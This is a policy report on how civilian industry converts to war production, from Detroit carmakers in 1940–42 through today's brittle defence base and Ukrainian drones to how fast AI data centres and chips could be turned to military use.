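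Clark (1942), in the *Harper's* article *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan*, thought that until the Army and Navy ordered specific products, it made little sense to argue about what percentage of the industry's machines could be converted. Almost all of the machines could have been converted to make millions of trucks, but a much smaller share to make machine guns or cartridge brass. On this view, Reuther's later claim of 85% meant as little as the industry's 10% or 15%. Clark suspected that the carmakers' real objections were to sharing engineering secrets with competitors and giving a union a say in management.

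In March 1941 Reuther met William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who was now running the government's production effort. They largely agreed about wings and fuselages, but Knudsen insisted that very few car plants could make aircraft engine parts. To settle the question, Reuther suggested that they walk through a plant together and see which machines they could use. Knudsen said he had no authority to take him into one. By the union's account, he offered blueprints of an engine instead, and Reuther was still waiting to see them ten months later, but Knudsen remembered the conversation differently.

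### From voluntary cuts to a halt

Meanwhile the industry was having one of its best years. In October 1940 the leading carmakers had resolved to put defence work ahead of changes to their models, but they went on to make and sell more than 4.3 million cars and trucks of the 1941 models. The government tried to reduce civilian production in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1941 | Knudsen proposes a 20% cut in car production from 1 August, and the companies largely agree |
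| Summer 1941 | Leon Henderson, who runs a rival agency for prices and civilian supply, orders a 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's staff |
| August 1941 | Knudsen announces a compulsory cut of 43% for the year that began on 1 August |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| January 1942 | The new War Production Board orders an end to passenger-car production once firms have filled their January quotas |
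| July 1942 | An estimated 95.1% of the industry is on defence work |

The size of the August cut is uncertain. Time magazine reported that quotas fell by 26.5% for the first four months and 50% over the full year, while most of the histories that Wanek follows give 43%.

The voluntary 20% cut was mild because the government measured it against production in the 1941 model year, which Time expected to reach 5.2 million vehicles, more than in any year except 1929. The cut would still have left about 4.2 million. The carmakers also had more than three months' notice, and they used it to stockpile steel and raise output, since a higher total in 1941 meant a higher quota in 1942. A government that announced a freeze on computing capacity in advance, and set each company's limit by what it had on the starting date, could expect a similar rush to build.

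Knudsen went slowly partly because skilled workers would lose their jobs and scatter if he stopped car production before the Army had placed enough orders. The union feared this too, and its statisticians expected a 50% cut to put 100,000 to 150,000 people out of work. The government made the August cut mainly to save materials. In 1939 the industry had used 18% of the country's steel, and it also used a lot of nickel, a metal needed for armour.

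Competition made voluntary conversion even harder. By January 1941, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, officials could see that no car company would convert its existing plants unless all its competitors did the same. A company that converted alone would have lost customers to the others. The carmakers' problem was much like that of two states considering a pause in AI development, except that the carmakers had a government above them. In 1942 that government stopped all passenger-car production, so no company lost customers to another.

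Carmakers raised their estimates of how much of their plant could be converted as cuts to car production approached. Alex Taub, an automotive engineer whose testimony Clark quotes, told a congressional committee in October 1941 that the carmakers had insisted the previous December that only 10% or 15% of their facilities could do defence work. He said they now freely admitted that 50% could, and perhaps 70% in some areas. The Truman Committee, a Senate inquiry into the defence programme, noted that carmakers changed their position only after the cuts had made car production impossible. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told the committee that the carmakers' early data had been inaccurate.

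Wanek found no direct evidence that the carmakers had deliberately misled the government. A company may honestly give a low figure if it thinks the question is how much capacity it could spare while still making cars, and a high one if it thinks car production is ending anyway. But the carmakers also had good reason to prefer the first question, since three of the large firms made $430 million in the first nine months of 1941, more than in all of 1940.

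By June 1942 the industry had converted 66% of its machine tools. Reuther and the toolmakers had therefore estimated the convertible share much more accurately than the carmakers, though that doesn't mean Reuther was right about his six-month timeline.

### What the 95% figure measures

The figure of 95.1% for July 1942 reflects what the companies were working on at the time. Passenger car production was banned, so almost anything they still made was for the war. Like the British figures for toys and machinery, the figure doesn't measure how much of the old equipment was in use, so it doesn't show that conversion was almost complete.

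Suppose a carmaker owns 100 machines. After the ban it stores 40 and uses 60 for war work. It also runs a new government plant with another 100 machines, all making weapons.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the company's current work that is military | 100% |
| Share of its old machines that it converted | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Share of its military work done on its old machines | 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5% |

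All three are reasonable measures of conversion, but only the second corresponds to the convertible share used in this report.

The actual figures were similar to these. Wanek reports that in October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62% of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and 38% in converted ones. The converted share probably rose after the ban, when the companies converted more of their own factories. Even so, most American wartime aircraft engines came from new plants.

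The 62% can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much of the work old plants could not have done. Car factories were unsuitable for some of that work, such as assembling tanks and bombers. But the government also paid for new plants because companies wouldn't give up their existing ones while competitors were still selling cars. The figure therefore reflects both technical and commercial limits, and nobody seems to have separated the two.

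Much of the car industry's military output before Pearl Harbor required almost no conversion of its plants. In 1941 the industry's military output was worth $933 million, about a quarter as much as its cars and trucks, and more than 56% of it was motor vehicles and their parts. Army trucks were similar enough to civilian ones that truck factories could usually make them with their existing equipment.

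### Machine tools and tolerances

The worst early shortage was of machine tools. In 1940 most of them came from about 200 small firms with fewer than 100 employees on average. Every defence industry ordered tools at once, and customers had to wait six to twelve months. Government purchasing added to the delay, because a company usually ordered its tools only after the contract for the tank or engine was final. Toolmakers could have built up a stock in advance, but they feared that cancelled orders would bankrupt them. Some factories hoarded tools that others needed.

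Carmakers also could not always buy the tools they needed ready-made. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its Dodge engine plant in Chicago and still had only three-quarters of them in late 1943. The government eventually dealt with the shortage by ordering tools before anyone had asked for them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed factories, bought $235 million worth in May 1941 and spent $1.36 billion in 1942, the peak year. By mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus.

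Even machines that could make the new part usually made fewer than before. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared a Cadillac car engine with the Allison aircraft engine. The Allison's connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, took 93 operations, and the Cadillac's took 25. If each operation took equally long, machines that had made 100 car rods a day would make about 27 aircraft rods. The Allison's crankshaft took 80 operations and the Cadillac's took 62, so on the same assumption the crankshaft machines would make about 78 for every 100 they had made before. A plant converting to the whole engine would therefore need to add more machines for some parts than for others.

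Aircraft engine parts also had to vary less in size than car parts. Reuther called this objection a "bugaboo" and pointed out that Cadillac's Detroit plant was already making some of the Allison's most difficult parts on retooled car machinery. He was right that it could be done, but according to Clark, the first tests at the engine plant Ford built in 1941 showed how difficult car companies found the work.

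*The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives average times for different kinds of project, from the start of work to full production:

| Project | Months |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switch an aircraft plant from one type of plane to another | 28 |
| Build a new aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Convert a car engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expand an aircraft plant already in production | 21 |

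The surprising result is that converting a car engine plant took about as long as building a new engine plant. The special machinery took as long to make as the new factory took to build, so having a factory already saved money and materials but very little time. If a company can put up the building while it waits for the tools:

*time until the plant is ready to start = the longer of building time and tool time*

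If a new building takes 9 months and the tools take 12, using an existing building saves no time. If the new building takes 15 months, using an existing one saves three. Conversion was usually quicker for other kinds of plant, but the 23 months for engines is a serious problem for Reuther's plan, because engines were central to it and he had allowed six months. He might have done somewhat better than 23 months if the government had pooled the industry's tools and toolmakers as he wanted, but it is hard to believe that he would have saved 17.

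### Tanks

Tank production used the car industry's people much more than its factories. Between 1920 and 1935 the Army built only 35 tanks, all by hand and to different designs. After the German victories of 1940 it wanted thousands. The Army turned first to locomotive makers, but Knudsen thought they were too used to building a few specialised machines at a time. He asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to mass-produce tanks.

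They decided to build a new factory because tanks needed large buildings with reinforced structures, a different layout and many more machine tools than cars did. The government paid for the factory, the Detroit Tank Arsenal, and Chrysler's engineers planned and ran it. Construction began in September 1940 and finished in April 1941. The plant needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to begin making the M3 tank, and Chrysler had barely started when the Army replaced the M3 with the M4. Keller said after the war that his company "never once" had all the tools its schedules called for.

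| Year | American tank production |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 |
| 1941 | 4,052 |
| 1942 | 24,997 |
| 1943 | 29,497 |

The arsenal and a second new plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, made 35,371 tanks during the war, or 40% of the American total. Older factories contributed by making parts, and the arsenal increasingly focused on final assembly. Under this arrangement a shortage of one part could delay assembly, and in November 1942 a lack of steel tracks held up more than 10,000 tanks. By 1943 the country had too much capacity. Its 16 tank plants could have made 7,705 tanks a month that year, but production never went above about 4,000, and four of the plants had closed by the end of the year.

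The M4's engine was a more literal case of conversion. According to a union record of a debate in March 1942, kept with Clark's article, each of the three big carmakers supplied a different engine. Chrysler combined several car engines into a single unit, General Motors used a pair of diesels, and Ford cut down an aircraft engine it had been developing. Reuther argued that Chrysler's version would be very hard to maintain in battle and that the industry should standardise on Ford's. Charles Wilson of General Motors replied that Ford's engine was new and might not work well in the tanks. In December the Army announced that it would use one engine for all its medium tanks, reportedly Ford's. Chrysler's design made good use of existing production lines, but if Reuther was right, it left crews with an engine that was very hard to maintain.

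### Willow Run

The B-24 bomber took longer still. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps wanted more B-24s than their designer, Consolidated, could build. The Air Corps chose Ford to make 100 sets of parts a month at a huge new government-financed plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. Consolidated and Douglas would assemble the parts at new plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa. In the spring of 1941, after President Roosevelt accepted a goal of 500 four-engined bombers a month, officials roughly tripled the planned size of Willow Run, which would now make 150 sets of parts and 200 complete planes a month.

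Ford worked on the Willow Run plant through the summer and autumn of 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft factories planned since June 1940 had produced a plane. On average, a new assembly plant delivered its first acceptable aircraft after 18 months and reached full operation after 31, and bomber plants were slower than fighter plants. At the average pace, a plant begun in the spring of 1941 would have delivered its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and reached full operation around the end of 1943. The assembly plants waiting for Ford's parts roughly followed this schedule. In December 1942, those at Fort Worth and Tulsa were running at 20% of capacity or less. In 1944, Willow Run produced a greater weight of aircraft than any other plant in the country.

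Changes to the design took up some of this time. According to Wanek, Ford had to make 372 modifications to the original B-24, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, or about 170 people working for a year. A new nose gun turret in 1943 took another 262,000 hours. To keep production going during design changes, Ford built planes in blocks, finishing a fixed number to the old design while it prepared the tools for the new one. This meant that some planes were already out of date when Ford delivered them.

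### What the car companies brought

In 1940, according to Time, Knudsen already doubted that carmakers would turn their specialised machines over to aircraft, but he hoped to use their "mass-production brains". Geschelin called production know-how the industry's major contribution, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* ranks its managers and engineers above its machinery and buildings.

Those engineers could redesign a weapon so that ordinary workers could make it in quantity. They were used to changing designs because new car models came out every year. The companies knew which firms to hire for parts they couldn't make themselves, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 firms in 43 states were working on the industry's defence contracts. After Pearl Harbor the carmakers set up a council through which they shared patents and production methods, much as Reuther had wanted, but they didn't give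 labour an equal voice.

Existing plants did best with products close to their peacetime work, such as trucks and jeeps, or with parts that other plants would assemble. This fits the list of wartime aircraft plants in Thorpe's *The American Warfare State*, which classifies Ford's smaller plants in Hamilton and Milford, Ohio, as converted and its Ypsilanti plant as new construction.

### What a comparison with AI has to match

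Clark's question of what an industry can be converted to has to be answered first. Some military uses of AI may be like the army truck, because the civilian product already does nearly the same job. Others may be like the tank, for which the car industry could supply excellent engineers but could use few of its existing machines.

The speed of conversion also depends on which input takes longest to get. In Detroit this was often machine tools, and a company waiting a year for them gained nothing from having an empty factory. For a data centre it is more likely to be testing and integration, or people who understand both the model and the weapon. If either takes two years, conversion takes at least that long, however quickly the chips can switch programs.

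A company's own estimate of how much it could convert depends on what it assumes about its civilian business. A cloud company that expects to keep its civilian customers has the same reason to give a low figure as the carmakers had in 1940, and that figure could rise sharply as soon as a government ended the civilian business. An independent survey of each machine would be better evidence. The survey should also report the 60% and the 100% in the invented example separately, because a data centre that does only military work may still have half its chips idle.

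AI may differ from cars most in how quickly design changes can be put into production. A new B-24 turret required new metal tools, while a developer can copy a revised model to thousands of machines almost at once. But if an army has to repeat its tests and retrain its crews for each version, frequent improvements could delay it much as they delayed Ford.

When the government stopped car production, the carmakers already had about $4 billion of munitions work, and Chrysler had been running its tank arsenal for nine months. A state that refuses to build military applications gives up this kind of head start.

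## Why conversion became harder after 1945

In 1941 a car company could start war work with army trucks, which it could usually make on equipment it already had. Civilian factories have no such starting point for most major weapons today. The wartime record is still a fair guide to conversion for goods that armies and civilians buy in much the same form, but not for fighters, warships, missiles or even artillery shells.

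### Two industries

During the Cold War the United States kept a permanent arms industry, so it had less need to convert a civilian one quickly. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the change to the Korean War. The country began that war with weapons left over from the Second World War, but it needed much more from industry once China intervened. Congress had already passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950. The act still lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and install machinery in private factories, but Congress soon dropped the powers to requisition goods and control prices and wages. Defence budgets then stayed high enough for the country to fight in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan without mobilising civilian industry.

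The companies that depended on those budgets worked under rules that few others had to follow. An ordinary manufacturer can quote a price without disclosing its costs, but a defence contractor often has to record its costs in a form that government auditors accept. If it also makes civilian goods in the same building, it has to divide the rent, power and managers' salaries between its military and civilian work. Jacques Gansler, who later ran the Pentagon's purchasing, argued in *Defense Conversion* (1995) that such rules pushed companies to keep military and commercial work apart even where the technology was similar. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed in its 1994 study of civil-military integration. It also blamed military specifications and the government's claims on companies' technical data, and it saw more potential for shared production of parts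 and components than of finished weapons.

Thirty years later the complaints have hardly changed. AIA (2025), the trade association of the big aerospace contractors, listed cost accounting, audits, cybersecurity and the handling of sensitive information among the rules it wanted the Pentagon to cut. Its members would save money if it got its way, but the Pentagon largely agrees about the accounting. In August 2026 it asked industry how to bring its audit rules closer to ordinary accounting standards, as Edwards (2026) reported. The deputy secretary has also ordered officials to remove accounting, audit and compliance barriers between military suppliers and the rest of the economy, according to the Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's current name for itself.)

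Secrecy would be harder to relax. Workers on the most advanced weapons need security clearances, which require background checks and have often had long backlogs even in peacetime. In a war, thousands of new workers would need them at once. Cancian and colleagues add that civilian factories often have weaker defences against hackers than military ones, so a plant might have to rebuild its computer network before it could receive a weapon's drawings.

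Weapons are also much further from civilian products than they were. An F-35 fighter has about 300,000 unique parts. When the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, replacing about 1,000 Turkish-made parts took several years. Stealth aircraft need materials and coatings that absorb or scatter radar waves, which no civilian customer wants. The military also buys such weapons in small numbers. In 2020 the US Navy planned to order 1.6 large surface warships a year. A shipyard working at that rate builds each ship individually, so there is no production line for a car company to copy or enlarge.

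After the Cold War the government deliberately let the arms industry shrink. Between 1989 and 1998 the defence budget fell by 40% after inflation, and in 1995 the Air Force bought no new fighters. William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told the heads of the leading contractors at a dinner that some of them would go out of business and that the Pentagon would let it happen. They merged instead, in deals worth $55 billion between 1992 and 1997. The new companies closed spare production lines, which made sense when orders were few but removed the reserve capacity for a long war. By 2018 a single manufacturer was building more than 80% of Army and Marine Corps vehicles on one assembly line. Robertson (2024), in *The Pentagon wants industry to transform again to meet demand. Can it?*, concludes that the Pentagon, which once thought the industry too large to sustain, now thinks it is too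 small to increase production quickly.

Spare capacity costs money every year and may never be useful. Participants at a 1981 conference at West Point concluded that industry could be ready for war only if it overproduced in peacetime and somebody paid for the waste. Even the Reagan government, which doubled spending on weapons between 1980 and 1985, built no standby factories.

### How long it would take to replace the arsenal

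Cancian and colleagues tried to measure how much spare capacity was left. For each weapon they estimated how long industry would need to replace the whole stock, working from budget documents in which the armed services report two production rates. The economical rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most a contractor can make with the factory and tools it has or already plans to have. Since a factory can't jump to its maximum overnight, they assumed that it would go on producing at the economical rate during a lead time:

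*years to replace = lead time + (stock − economical rate × lead time) ÷ maximum rate*

The Army had 639 Apache attack helicopters. The manufacturer could make 98 a year at the economical rate and 144 at the maximum, with a lead time of one year. Replacing them all would take 4.8 years at the maximum rate (1 + (639 − 98) ÷ 144) and 6.5 years at the economical rate.

Across the 38 major programmes with usable data, the average was 13.8 years at the economical rate and 8.4 years at the maximum. Tripling output would bring the average below five years, but running three shifts instead of one does not triple it, because many factories run short of space or tools long before they are working around the clock.

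The averages, in years, varied a good deal with the kind of equipment. (Wheeled vehicles are a separate cut through the same data, so they overlap with other rows.)

| Kind of equipment | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Mission support | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Command, communications, computers and intelligence | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Ground systems | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.9 |
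| Missiles and munitions | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Space systems | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Cancian and colleagues used wheeled vehicles as a test because civilian industry makes so many similar ones. The vehicles took 3.3 years on average, compared with 5.6 for everything else. The medians are closer, at 3.2 and 4.2 years, so a few very slow programmes account for much of the difference in the averages. Computers and communications equipment, the category closest to AI, were also fairly quick.

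Ships would take far longer to replace. At the surge rate, the Navy would need about 40 years for its large surface warships and 54 for its aircraft carriers. The study's own inputs imply about 32 years for submarines, not the 19.6 it reports, because replacing 71 boats at three a year takes nearly 24 years and the study allows another 8.6 for delivery.

These numbers are rough. Some programme offices seem to have tripled the economical rate without checking whether the factory could reach that rate, and one satellite office entered annual figures as monthly ones. Of 87 major programmes, fewer than half had usable data. The Pentagon may now have better figures. In 2026 it gave contractors 21 days to send plans for faster weapons production, but it had not released the results by late September (Oliverio 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*).

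The median time to replace a military stock rose from 4.3 years in 1999 to 7.2 in 2020. Cancian and colleagues take this as a sign that industry has become more brittle, and they suspect that mergers are the cause. That seems likely, but the data can't confirm it. Replacement time is the size of the stock divided by the production rate, so it also rises if the armed services want a bigger stock.

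In a war, industry would have to replace losses, possibly much faster than it replaces equipment in peacetime. Cancian assumes, based on past tank battles, that an intense war between major powers would destroy about 1% of the American tank force each day. That is roughly 390 tanks a month, and the factory could make 29 a month. Tanks from training units and repair shops would fill the gap for about two months. By the tenth month the Army would have 158 tanks left, enough for two brigades out of fifteen.

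People have become interested in conversion again because the existing arms industry could not sustain a long war on its own, as the surge rates show. These rates do not measure conversion directly, since they cover only existing arms factories.

### Why strong civilian industry is not enough

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubt that a strong civilian economy can make up for a lack of experience with weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare two attempts to match a leading military power. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to match Britain's new Dreadnought battleship, largely because its steel, machinery and electrical firms already had most of the skills needed. China had a vast industry, had access to foreign technology and spied extensively, yet it struggled for many years to match American stealth fighters, above all their engines.

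They attribute the difficulty to the growing complexity of weapons. The number of ways a weapon's parts can interfere with each other grows faster than the number of parts. Engineers learn to solve such problems by building, testing and failing, and much of what they learn never appears in a drawing that a spy could steal. A company doesn't gain this knowledge by making good cars. This also explains why the lead in stealth aircraft has lasted for decades, while leads in commercial AI models have lasted for months.

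The Chinese case shows that the barrier caused a long delay but was not permanent, since China has since put Chinese-made engines into its stealth fighters. The argument also concerns the world's best weapons, and a state that quickly needs thousands of adequate weapons may not have to match an American fighter.

For a state considering restraint, regulation matters differently from complexity, because complexity slows conversion in every country while accounting rules slow it only in the country that wrote them. A rival without such rules could convert faster. Calvert (2026), in *How to maximize American manufacturing capacity*, fears this. He chairs the committee that writes the defence budget in the House of Representatives, and he maintains that China "has effectively integrated its civilian sector for wartime ramp-up" and buys weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. He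 was asking for money for a programme and gave no source for either claim. His figure for Chinese shipbuilding capacity, 232 times that of the United States, makes the concern easier to take seriously. A commercial shipyard could build transports and supply ships with little change, though it would have much more trouble with a submarine.

### Shells and drones

The war in Ukraine has tested both kinds of product at the same time. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's allies tried to make more 155-millimetre artillery shells, the standard size for Western heavy guns. Ukraine set out to make small drones that a pilot steers into a target through a video link. The approximate monthly figures below come from American and Ukrainian officials.

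| Product | Start | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 155 mm shells | 14,000 a month, early 2022 | 28,000, October 2023; 40,000, mid-2025 | 2.9 times in about 40 months |
| Ukrainian first-person-view drones | 20,000 a month, January 2024 | 200,000, January 2025 | 10 times in 12 months |

At those rates, shell production doubled about every 26 months and drone production about every 3.6 months. The US Army had hoped to make 100,000 shells a month by the end of 2025 but fell short. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but by the deadline it had delivered a little over half of them, some from existing stocks.

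Almost no part of an artillery shell has a civilian equivalent, even though the shell looks simple. One factory forges and machines the thick steel body, another fills it with high explosive, and others make the fuse and the propellant. The United States stopped producing TNT, a standard filling, in 1986. The Army had closed or mothballed most of its Second World War munitions plants, and after 2022 it had to start building again.

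The small drones built in Ukraine grew out of a hobby. Hobbyists were already racing drones with the same kinds of motors, cameras, radios, batteries and control chips, and much of the software was free. Ukrainian workshops could buy the parts, mostly from China, and assemble them on ordinary benches. The main thing they added for military use was an explosive charge, often a warhead from an existing rocket-propelled grenade.

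The comparison favors the drones in several ways. Drone production started from a low base, and a drone is not equivalent to a shell, which carries more explosive and can't be jammed in flight. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, while American shell makers wanted long contracts before they spent money on new plants. Urgency must explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why American wheeled vehicles had shorter replacement times than other equipment under the same government and budget. How much the military product differs from the civilian one seems to be the better general explanation.

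Even a weapon that closely resembles a civilian product has some purely military parts, and a shortage of these can limit production. If workshops can assemble 200,000 drones a month but explosives plants can fill only 50,000 warheads, the army gets 50,000 armed drones. A country that is very good at conversion may also depend on another country's civilian industry. Much of the civilian industry behind Ukraine's drones was in China, whose government could restrict exports.

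An army can make conversion easier by setting fewer requirements. In Iraq, roadside bombs caused up to 60% of American casualties at one stage, and the Pentagon needed trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast. It set only minimal requirements, relied heavily on products already on the market, and tested the trucks while factories were building them. Nine companies received contracts for up to 4,100 vehicles a year each, and twelve manufacturers eventually took part. The Army got its trucks, but it then had to maintain between 50 and 300 variants, which was expensive and inconvenient. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, pushed the programme himself, and Cancian and colleagues doubt that it would have moved quickly, or perhaps at all, without him.

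### A reserve of civilian factories

Congress has tried to prepare some conversion in advance. In June 2025 the House of Representatives proposed $131.7 million for a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network of commercial factories ready to switch to military production in a crisis. The idea came from a study that the businessman Michael Bloomberg commissioned. As Calvert describes the plan, the Pentagon would certify companies, keep a national register of what they can make, and pay for some of the equipment they need to adapt their production lines.

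Wanek supports the idea but calls the sum "insufficient" for any lasting effect on production. He expects that the government would have to pay for some tools, as it did before the Second World War, and offer tax credits, loans or grants, because companies would otherwise have little reason to accept the audits. He doesn't say how much would be enough, and wants research on whether the benefits would justify the cost.

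Two comparisons support him. The War Department surveyed about 25,000 companies between the wars, and $131.7 million split among that many would come to only about $5,300 each. The federal agency that financed factories in the 1940s ordered $235 million worth of machine tools in May 1941 alone, when a dollar bought much more. The $131.7 million could still pay for a register and a few small trial orders, like the one that helped Winchester before the war.

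Congress established the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network in the defence authorisation act of December 2025 but did not specify how much money it would get, according to the trade news site Manufacturing Dive. The act told the Pentagon to produce a plan within 90 days and to certify the first factory by fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The final spending bill included money to set the network up, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The Department of War's *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network (CRMN)* page invites manufacturers to register their interest and mentions no certified factory. *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network Wants You; Where the Robots Reside*, an October article by Scimeca, De Lombaerde and colleagues (2026), suggests by its title that the network was still recruiting after the deadline.

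A factory that makes tractor parts has to change its tools, materials, inspections and perhaps half its suppliers before it can make missile parts. This makes the task harder than supporters of the network suggest when they compare it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to lend the Pentagon aircraft and crews in an emergency. An airliner can carry soldiers in the same seats as tourists, so it doesn't need refitting.

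Wanek therefore suggests that converted companies make complete products only where these are simple and needed in bulk, such as wheeled vehicles, small-calibre ammunition, medical supplies and commercial drones. For fighters, warships and advanced missiles, they would supply parts to the existing contractors, much as car plants supplied the aircraft industry. He accepts that converted production lines alone may be unable to make many of today's most advanced weapons.

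AI conversion is likewise fast where the military buys nearly the same product as everyone else. A model that summarises reports for a company can do similar work for an army headquarters, which could probably start using it within months if it accepted the commercial version with few changes. A model that guides a missile needs sensors, rugged computers and live tests that no civilian customer has paid for. The same data centre might therefore have a convertible share close to one for summarising reports, but a conversion time of several years for missile guidance.

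## How quickly data centres and chips can serve a war

The chips in a commercial data centre can run military software without modification, so most of the delay in converting the centre to military use comes from getting legal control of the site, moving its customers elsewhere, securing it and connecting it to the armed forces. The delays are different for chip factories and for chips built into weapons, and a new factory takes years to build.

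### Who has the compute

Most AI compute is in the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number but about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

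China's largest data centres are small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough figures for companies at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The rows overlap because Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google.

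| Company | H100-equivalents | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | owned |
| Meta | 2.3 million | owned |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | rented |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | rented |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | mostly owned |

The total has grown a lot since then, though estimates differ. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million. Growth at Epoch AI's recent rate of 2.6 times a year would give only about 32 million.

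Governments don't publish how much of this their armed forces use, but the share is probably small. Epoch AI lists the likely users outside the leading laboratories as smaller language-model developers and groups working on images, biology, robotics and recommendations. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for all its US government customers, covering both secret and unclassified work, which is only slightly more than the capacity of its one campus at New Carlisle.

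### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, much of it through foreign cloud services. The compute located abroad would be the least dependable part of China's supply in a war, because Beijing can't order a data centre in Malaysia to take on military work as it can one in Inner Mongolia.

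Since 19 November 2026 the United States has restricted this kind of renting in peacetime too. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control office, said it wants to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

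Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis, has roughly 400 times the threshold amount.

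Splitting the work among several sites won't necessarily avoid the rule, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies if an owner buys chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule will probably limit China's models more than it limits the compute China could use in a war. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips can bring the model home and keep it after the lease ends, but it may never have the model if it can't rent the chips.

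### Converting a data centre

The table gives rough times for converting a large commercial AI data centre that is already running. The first two are based on deadlines in American regulations, and the others are estimates.

| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Legal order | two or three weeks in the United States if the company complies; uncertain in China |
| Moving customers | up to about three months |
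| Security clearances and isolation | several months, or weeks if the staff already have clearances |
| Links to forces | weeks for a headquarters; a year or more for a new weapon |
| Power | no delay at an existing site; possibly years at a new one |

In the United States, military priority orders under the Defense Production Act can cover services and facilities as well as goods. A company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's rating. It may refuse to supply something it doesn't normally sell. This exception would be little help to a cloud company, which already rents out computing time, but a model developer that has never sold a targeting system would have a better case for refusing to supply one.

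The act doesn't let the president simply seize a data centre. The conscription law lets the government take over a plant that refuses certain defence orders, but Congress wrote that provision with factories in mind, and a court might not apply it to cloud computing.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state broader powers. Once China has ordered mobilisation, governments from county level upward can requisition civilian facilities and equipment. Owners must comply and are compensated afterwards. This process is probably quicker than the American one, but China hasn't tested the law in a major war.

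Moving customers may be fairly easy, because large data centres already change tenants. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its owner, and a government could take over a site under a similar contract. The November rule sets a 90-day deadline for getting a licence, which suggests how long American officials think a data centre needs to deal with its customers, although it is not a deadline for clearing the machines.

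Taking chips that a company uses for itself would be quicker still. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to recommending posts and advertisements. Meta could stop some of that work without moving any customer's data. Half of its chips would provide about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Securing a data centre is likely to take longer. An army could use a commercial site with few changes to plan routine supply deliveries, but to handle secret intelligence there it would have to cut the site off from public networks, vet the people who maintain it, and find a safe way to bring in software updates. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a CSIS paper by the American general Jake Kwon and the researcher Benjamin Jensen, proposes that the Army help protect commercial data centres with teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists.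 It also mentions proposals to put data centres on military bases. Both measures would save time in a war if the Army took them beforehand.

An army could also move the chips to a building it already guards. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of the year it needed only weeks. An army could match that speed only if the building already had enough electricity and cooling.

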